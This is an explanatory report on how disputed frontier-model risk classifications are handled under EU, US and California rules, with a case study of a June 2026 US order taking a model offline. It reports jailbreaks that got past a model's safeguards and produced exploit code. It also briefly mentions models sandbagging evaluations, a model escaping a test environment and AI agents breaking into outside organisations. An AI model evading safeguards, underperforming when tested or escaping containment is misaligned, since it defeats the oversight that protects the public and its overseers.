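# Who bears the risk while a frontier model's risk classification is contested

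## What is being disputed, and who is exposed while the dispute lasts?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, explain laboratory methods and work through long tasks on a computer, so it may also help someone break into a network or grow a pathogen. To manage that danger, companies and governments set capability thresholds. A model above a threshold counts as dangerous, and its developer takes on extra duties. Some thresholds are stated levels of ability, while others use a stand-in such as the computing power used in training. A model's classification is the decision that it lies above or below a threshold.

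Developers and regulators sometimes disagree about a model's risk classification, and resolving the dispute can take weeks or years. In the meantime, a court, an agency or the developer must decide whether everyone, some people or no one may use the model. That decision also determines who bears the loss if the classification proves wrong.

### Thresholds, safeguards and access

Most thresholds began as company policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, surveyed twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. These thresholds usually describe the help a model could give to a person with a stated level of skill. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological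 or nuclear weapons.

Legislators have often preferred numerical thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its provisional reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Anyone with the records can check such a count. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so the definition can stop matching the danger it was meant to catch. A developer can therefore dispute whether the count is a meaningful measure of risk, though it can hardly dispute the count itself.

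Safeguards are meant to keep users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, search usage records for misuse, and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block suspicious ones. (These classifiers are unrelated to the model's own risk classification.) A jailbreak is a way to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the US government forced the company's model Claude Fable 5 offline that June, grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a probably harmless request that the classifier blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

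Most of this protection depends on the developer running the model on computers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall the copies. The cautious alternative is staged access, in which the developer admits vetted users first and the public later.

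### What a developer can contest

A simple formula shows where the disagreements enter. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the harm expected in a year from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm done by each success. What AI adds is the harm with the model minus the harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack. They then scale the harm with AI by a factor s for the way the developer releases the model: 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

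A developer can dispute the measured capability by denying that its model raises N or P by much. It can dispute s, read a little broadly, by arguing that safeguards and access limits keep the exposure low. Or it can argue that attackers already have equally good tools, so little is left after the subtraction. The formula does not settle any of these disputes. Anterola and colleagues offer their cyber figures as illustrations, and they found the evidence for biology too thin to support a numerical threshold.

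Biology illustrates why capability is hard to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They attempted a sequence of tasks modelling how to build a virus from its genetic code. Of these people, 76 had only the internet, while 77 also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with AI finished the core sequence, compared with five without it.

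In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer, some for as long as 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

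Both results can be right. People doing laboratory work fail in ways that people answering questions do not, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two results that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But if a threshold depends on whether a model "significantly helps" a novice, a developer will cite the laboratory trial and a regulator will cite the computer tasks. The regulator can also cite the laboratory trial, because only nine people finished, too few to distinguish modest help from none. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also old by now, and a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

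Smaller trials leave even more room for dispute. The developer of Beam tested whether its model gave novices more help than the rival model Kimi K3 in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the result was not statistically significant and included a large outlier, yet the developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few participants. Comparing two models also cannot show how much either one adds to what a novice could do without them. Low scores can also be misleading because, in experiments, some models have performed below their real ability when evaluated, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging.

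The thresholds also don't always specify what a test should measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that company thresholds often leave open whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. Companies fill the gaps themselves by deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that nobody compels them to disclose that these are decisions.

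Whether safeguards should count in a model's classification is partly a question of legal drafting. The 2023 US order covered dangerous models even if they reached users with safeguards in place. OpenAI's policy also classifies models by capability, then requires safeguards before release, so good safeguards can allow a model to be released without changing its classification. Where safeguards do count, the dispute is about how well they work. On 9 June 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that a few hours' access to Fable 5 had been enough to develop a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. The institute described "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) maintained that no tester had found a universal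 one. Both accounts can be true, because the institute reported only progress toward a universal jailbreak. But they support different decisions, and the industry has no agreed severity scale for choosing between them.

The remaining argument concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing models and other tools already pose. Anthropic also made this argument, after checking the jailbreak behind the government's order and finding that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep those flaws from an attacker. The argument is good for what this jailbreak was shown to produce, but a regulator may be worried about what the next one will produce.

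A model's classification also depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that most company frameworks compare new models with existing AI, so the baseline can rise with every release. If ten successive models each increase the risk by 5% over the one before, the total risk rises by 63%, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

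### Two ways of getting it wrong

While a model's classification is disputed, its interim status can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful hold occurs when the model is withheld and the classification later proves mistaken, and a wrongful release occurs when the model is available and the classification later proves correct. A release is wrongful because it exposes people to risk, even if no catastrophe follows. A dangerous model may be on sale for two months without anyone doing much harm with it.

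| Who | Loss under a wrongful hold | Loss under a wrongful release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, customers who leave, part of its lead | Liability, reputation, a forced withdrawal later |
| Customers | Products that stop working, the cost of switching | Disruption later, when more of their work depends on the model |
| Defenders, such as security teams | A tool for finding flaws before attackers do | More attacks, by people with the same tool |
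| Third parties | Benefits they would have had, such as safer software | Injury, theft or outages caused by strangers |
| Competitors | Usually little, and they may gain customers; the same strict standard may hit them next | Sales, if they held back their own models out of caution |
| The state | Credibility, and its own use of the model | Emergency costs, damage to national security |

A developer under a hold knows what it is losing and has a strong reason to contest it. Its loss grows quickly because the best models improve from month to month, and a model released late may no longer be at the frontier. People who would be harmed by a wrongful release can't identify themselves in advance, and they have no contract with the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices and that legal liability for them remains unclear. Part of the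 risk of a release therefore falls on people who have no say in it and may never be compensated.

Defenders lose whether the model stays available or is withheld. If a security team uses a model to repair software, withdrawing it harms both the team and everyone who runs that software. A hold can therefore put third parties at risk too, particularly if attackers can use other models. Weighing these losses against each other is a separate problem that requires estimates of how likely each error is.

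### Keeping things as they are

Keeping things as they are until the dispute is resolved means different things depending on the model's status when the dispute began.

If the developer has not yet released the model, leaving things as they are keeps it off the market while the dispute lasts. The developer loses time, and customers lose only the prospect of using the model, since nobody has built a business on it. The regulator can therefore delay the release without winning the argument.

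A released model ordered off the market is a harder case, because the existing state of affairs could mean either the situation before the order, when people were using the model, or the one after it, when they no longer could. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people when the order arrived. A developer in that position will ask to restore the earlier situation, and a regulator will answer that the order is now the existing state. If the weights are public, an order can make hosting sites remove the model, but copies already downloaded remain in use.

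In the mildest case, the model is already released and its developer only acquires new duties. Since August 2026, as Martino Lena describes, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. Unless those measures restrict the model, the public can use it whichever side wins. The open question is whether the developer must test, report and add protections while it contests the classification. If the duties later prove unfounded, the developer will have spent money and staff time on them and cannot take back documents it has handed over, but it loses far less than it would under a hold. Pausing the duties leaves the public with the same model and fewer checks on it, so a developer that wins a pause shifts nearly all of the remaining risk onto other people.

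### The possible interim statuses

Between full release and a full hold there are several intermediate arrangements, here ordered from the most open to the most closed.

- **Open-weight release.** Anyone can download and modify the model. This is a poor interim status, since no later decision can undo it.
- **Ordinary public access.** The developer runs the model on its own servers with its usual safeguards, and can still change them or shut the model off.
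- **Public access with added duties.** Users notice little, but the developer must monitor, keep records or report to the regulator. Even this has a price: Anthropic said that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, its own policy for investigating jailbreaks, carried real costs with customers.
- **Public access with precautionary safeguards.** The developer applies the protections for the higher risk level before anyone has settled that the model belongs there. Several companies did this in 2025 when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Users pay in refused requests. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak reported in June 2026, it also began to stop more harmless coding work.
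- **Staged access.** Only vetted users get the model. DW reported that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in this way.
- **A hold with testing.** The public has no access, but the developer and outside evaluators keep working with the model, which may produce the evidence that ends the dispute.
- **A full hold.** Nobody uses the model, inside the company or out. Some risk remains even then, because someone could steal the weights.

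One model can have two of these statuses at once. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. At launch, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The intermediate statuses require a developer to tell its users apart, which it may be unable to do. The order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

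## What status does a disputed model have under today's rules?

In the European Union, a disputed model normally stays on the market, and its developer takes on the extra duties at once, even if it disputes the classification. The United States relies on a voluntary federal review set up in June 2026. California also holds large developers to their own published safety policies.

### How a model enters the EU's top category

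The AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is roughly the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above the computing threshold of 10^25 operations. A model also belongs there if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which is called designation.

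The first route requires no decision by anyone. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is in the category, and its developer owes the extra duties, from the moment the model meets the condition. A developer that disagrees is therefore asking for an exemption from a rule that already applies to it, and there is no order that a court or an official could pause.

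Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually know in advance because they reserve computing power long before they use it, so the guidelines call for an estimate of the total before the main training run begins. The notice must give that estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it. A developer that expects to stay under the threshold must keep checking its total during and after training.

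In its notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The notice can come so early that the model may not exist yet, so the guidelines accept forecasts of test scores, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the results of smaller models. This helps the developer, but it also means that the first evidence in the dispute may be the developer's own prediction.

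### What the developer has to prove

The developer bears the burden of proof. Its simplest argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can support this with test results and with details of the model's size, design, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This demanding standard suggests that the developer loses a close case.

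The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 operations should have an easier case than one at 10^26. To be exempt, a model must fall short of a capability level that the Commission expects to rise as the best models improve. A model well over the compute threshold but a generation behind the leaders may therefore have a reasonable claim to an exemption. Stalling does not obviously help, though, because the guidelines compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification.

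A developer could instead concede that its model is highly capable and argue that it still presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, it cannot base this argument on safeguards, whether in place or planned. It can only count them towards its duty to reduce the risk. The classification therefore does not depend on s, the factor for how a model is released in the earlier formula for expected harm.

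This makes sense because a classification that depended on safeguards might have to change after every new jailbreak, and outsiders made progress against Fable 5's safeguards within hours. But it also means that a developer with excellent protections gets the same label as one with poor ones. It is also unclear what remains of the second argument. The Commission's *General FAQ* still allows a developer to show that a model lacks systemic risk "for other reasons", but it gives no example.

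If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. The developer may also see the file, except for other people's secrets. The final decision must give reasons, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' account of the procedure sets a deadline for it.

### The duties continue during the dispute

Under paragraph 41 of the guidelines, presenting arguments with the notification does not suspend the developer's obligations. The missing deadline matters more as a result, because the developer must comply while it waits for an answer. In some legal systems, contesting a decision automatically pauses it, which is called suspensive effect, but the Commission reads the AI Act as providing no such pause.

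Suppose a developer notifies the Commission in January that a planned model will need 2 × 10^25 operations, and attaches its arguments. Training passes 10^25 in March, and the Commission decides in October. The developer owes the duties from March whether or not the Commission accepts its arguments. Acceptance frees it only from the day in October when it learns of the decision, so if it ignored the duties over the summer, it would still have broken the rules.

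| Event | Effect on the extra duties |
|---|---|
| Training passes 10^25 operations | They begin |
| The developer files arguments against the classification | None |
| The Commission rejects the arguments | They continue, and the developer has owed them since the model met the condition |
| The Commission accepts the arguments | They end when the developer learns of the decision |
| The Commission designates a model as equivalent to the most advanced | They begin when the developer learns of the decision |
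| The Commission finds a model that should have been notified | The developer has owed them since the model met the condition, and may face a fine |

After an acceptance, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse the acceptance. It can also designate the same model later by the second route.

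The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The developer can request reassessment only after six months, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

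This procedure requires new reasons, such as that the model has fallen behind the frontier or that newer evidence shows its risks to be smaller. A developer that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence would have to go to court, because the mistake is not a new fact. A developer whose arguments against the compute presumption failed would apparently have to do the same, because Article 52 offers reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission designated as equivalent.

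All this rests partly on the Commission's interpretation. Article 52 does not specify whether arguments suspend the duties, and the guidelines do not bind developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that relies on a different reading risks facing enforcement and having to challenge it in court.

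As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced that it has accepted any developer's arguments or designated any model. It also does not seem to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. Even with a list, an accepted exemption might be hard to spot, because the list would cover only models in the category. The alert route is also very new, since the scientific panel had only recently met for the first time when the Commission issued *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) at the end of July. So there is no public example from which to judge how long a dispute takes or how strong a developer's evidence must be.

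### What the duties cost, and what they leave open

The extra duties do not by themselves bar a release. According to the *General FAQ*, a developer must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft. The Commission promised to work closely with cooperative developers during the first year so that their models could reach the EU market without delay.

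In the EU, a disputed model can therefore stay available to the public, but its developer must meet added duties. If the developer later wins, some of the money it spent on those duties will still have been useful, since a company would want to protect an expensive model from theft whatever its classification. The cost may fall more heavily on a small developer that trained one model slightly above the threshold.

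The Act excuses developers of open-weight models from some paperwork if they publish the weights under a genuinely free licence, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer contesting that classification must therefore prepare the full documentation during the dispute. It may also publish the weights during that time, as long as it meets its duties. If the Commission later confirmed that the model belonged in the higher category, nobody could recall the copies.

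The duty to reduce risk can require a developer to hold a model back. Many developers show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each developer makes this judgement under a policy it wrote, and a developer confident enough to contest its model's classification is unlikely to judge the risks unacceptable.

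There is another gap for older models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties took effect into line. The presumption may matter little for those models until then. This concession is less significant than it was, because those models are now far behind the best ones.

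### When the Commission can order a hold

The Commission can also request under Article 93 of the Act that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although a disputed classification alone is not sufficient grounds. It may fine a developer that refuses. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

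A faster power comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026. Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order interim measures before it has even opened formal proceedings, including one that prevents a model from reaching the market. It needs two things:

- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
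- a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that it appears to have done so on a first look at the evidence.

A developer that contests its classification but keeps doing the evaluations and reports gives the Commission little basis for that second finding. If it stops because it expects to win, stopping is itself the apparent infringement. Paragraph 41 therefore affects the risk of a hold as well as who pays for the paperwork.

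The industry association CCIA Europe objected to this power while it was still a draft. In *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), it argued that EU law allows such measures against AI systems, meaning finished products, but not against the underlying models. It also objected that a hold on a model would disable many products built on it and might be technically unworkable for open models, and that the draft gave the developer no right to be heard first. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the provision or, failing that, to add a hearing and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk.

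The Commission kept the provision without adding either condition. It raised the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, but CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. Developers cannot see the Commission's file until they have received the preliminary findings. An interim order can come before then, so a developer might have to contest a hold without knowing all the evidence behind it.

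The complaint about the hearing seems to me the stronger of the two. 

A developer can answer a hearing's questions in days, but it may permanently lose customers because of a hold. The Commission already grants a hearing before it rejects a developer's arguments on classification, where much less is at stake. The complaint about legal authority is harder to judge. The Act lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal, but issuing an urgent order after a first look at the evidence is a different power, and the regulation is based on articles about evaluations and fines. A court may have to decide whether the Commission has that power.

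The Commission has started to use its milder powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. On 11 September, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

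Those incidents also exposed uncertainty about how the Act applies to models not yet on the market. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The guidelines, however, count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and apply the risk duties throughout. If the Act does not cover models before release, a developer may owe few of these duties while it keeps a disputed model in the laboratory, even though a model under test can do harm outside it.

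### A voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order is mainly about cybersecurity, but it also sets out a category of model called the "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order did not define this term and gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified benchmarking process, led by the National Security Agency (NSA). The results determine whether a model's cyber abilities put it in the category.

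The order sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers let the government examine a new model for 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A developer can decline to take part, or can release the model after the 30 days even if it and the government still disagree. The Congressional Research Service says the arrangement stops short of licensing or required clearance, and warns that it will leave gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

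The order's published tasks include no procedure for a developer to challenge the result. In the EU, a developer knows the number that triggered its classification and can argue that it is misleading. With a classified test, a developer may have much less to argue with, because it may not learn which tasks the model performed or what score counted as dangerous. Publishing a detailed test of cyber attacks could help attackers and would let developers train for it. But secrecy makes errors harder to find, and the government has less reason to create an appeals process when the system is voluntary.

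In practice, a government request may carry more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic was publicly responding to a directive, issued under separate authority, that had taken Fable 5 offline. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that suspension affects companies' compliance with the order. DW reported that OpenAI was asked to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, and access was staged without a public finding that the model had crossed a threshold. A developer in that position has no decision to contest and little to show its customers or investors to explain the delay.

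The order's benchmark tests cyber abilities, so it does not cover the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. While that risk is disputed, the model's status depends largely on the developer's own policy.

### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Company policies rely on tests of a model's ability to help a novice, and those tests may be inconclusive. The EU's compute threshold avoids this uncertainty because a count of operations is either above or below 10^25. Two cases from 2025 set the pattern for what developers do when tests are inconclusive.

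In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stricter than those it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The policy then in force required the company to treat such a model as though it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous biological and chemical work, and tightened its security against theft of the model's weights.

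OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The framework requires strong safeguards before a High model is released.

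Both companies in effect reversed the burden of proof by applying the safeguards until someone could show that a model was not dangerous, rather than waiting for evidence that it was. They paid for the safeguards but did not have to delay a release while experts argued about laboratory skills.

This worked because the companies had the safeguards ready. At a higher threshold, where nobody yet knows how to build adequate safeguards, treating a model as though it had crossed the threshold would mean not releasing it. A company then has a much stronger reason to decide that the evidence is good enough to place the model below the threshold. It can also rewrite its policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the company's unconditional promise to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready.

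### When outsiders say the developer did too little

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives these policies some legal force. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

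In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then alleged that the release had violated SB 53, and OpenAI defended its decision to release the model.

The group argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without further safeguards that its framework required for a model classified as High, a classification the group did not object to. These safeguards were meant to prevent the model itself from acting on aims that its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction. It said that its indirect tests and internal experts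 had found no such autonomy in the model, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company treated uncertainty unevenly. It had no definitive proof that the model had High cyber ability, but assumed that it did. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but there it accepted indirect evidence that the model was below the threshold, and so avoided the additional safeguards. The same framework can thus be applied cautiously to one threshold and permissively to another, and the company that wrote it is the first to interpret it.

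SB 53 does little while such a dispute is unresolved. It has no procedure for pausing a release when an outsider complains, and only the attorney general can bring a case under it, so the Midas Project cannot. The maximum penalty is also small for a company of OpenAI's size. If the Midas Project was right, users and third parties bore the additional risk from the day of release.

Outsiders in the EU have somewhat better access to the regulator. The AI Office takes complaints from businesses that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its developer of breaking the Act, and it runs a separate channel for whistleblowers. If a business's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the business comment before closing them. A complaint does not suspend the model's release, but it can provide the evidence of an infringement that the Commission needs for an interim order.

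## What happened when the US government took a disputed model offline in June 2026?

In June 2026, for the first time, the US government forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model that was already on sale, Claude Fable 5. The hold lasted less than three weeks and ended in a negotiated settlement, with no ruling on whether the model had been too dangerous to sell.

### From release to shutdown

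Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, when its relations with security officials were already strained. Since April it had been giving selected organisations access to its first Mythos model through Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders find and repair flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 the administration had approved. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

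Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

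Accounts of Friday, 12 June differ. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An unnamed source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company got 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Nobody disputes that the models were still running at 5:21 p.m., when a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

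The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter applied "until further notice", threatened civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for all users because it could not tell Americans from foreign nationals.

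### Did a narrow bypass justify a recall?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. He also said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

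Sacks's account is the basis for the claim that Amodei refused to fix the bypass, as opposed to refusing to pull the model. But Anthropic openly considered the bypass minor, so it is easy to believe the company did not treat it as an emergency.

Anthropic said the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. It also said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

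Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and, according to Fortune (2026), has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Her opinion carries some weight, though Anthropic chose her as the reviewer.

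Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models could produce. The government was concerned with the abilities that the safeguards restricted. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The recall denied attackers almost nothing if the technique worked only for routine defensive requests. But if it could also unlock abilities that only Mythos had, it hardly mattered that weaker models could find the same easy flaws.

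In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that could help decide between these possibilities. It would use real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would attack the code using Fable 5 and the bypass, while others tried with the weaker models. Anthropic concluded from its own review that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published account does not describe a test like this.

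On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger case about this particular bypass. It named the models it had tested, while the government published neither its evidence nor the order. Rasser (2026) says in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it remains unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's claims. The government may have had better evidence than it showed, but outsiders cannot give much weight to evidence they have not seen.

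The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted partners were already using that model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have. Reported concern about Chinese access explains it better. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. If officials did suspect this, the government was asking Anthropic to fix the jailbreak while also worrying about Chinese access.

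Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

### Why the order took effect at once

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires a single company to get a licence, without the published proposal and comment period that a new rule usually needs. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that the government keeps these letters private, and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

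The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order applied to people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

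It is much less clear whether using a model counts as receiving an export. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, while the weights stay on those servers. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

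Lawyers disagreed about how serious this problem was. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled information. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown accepted that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

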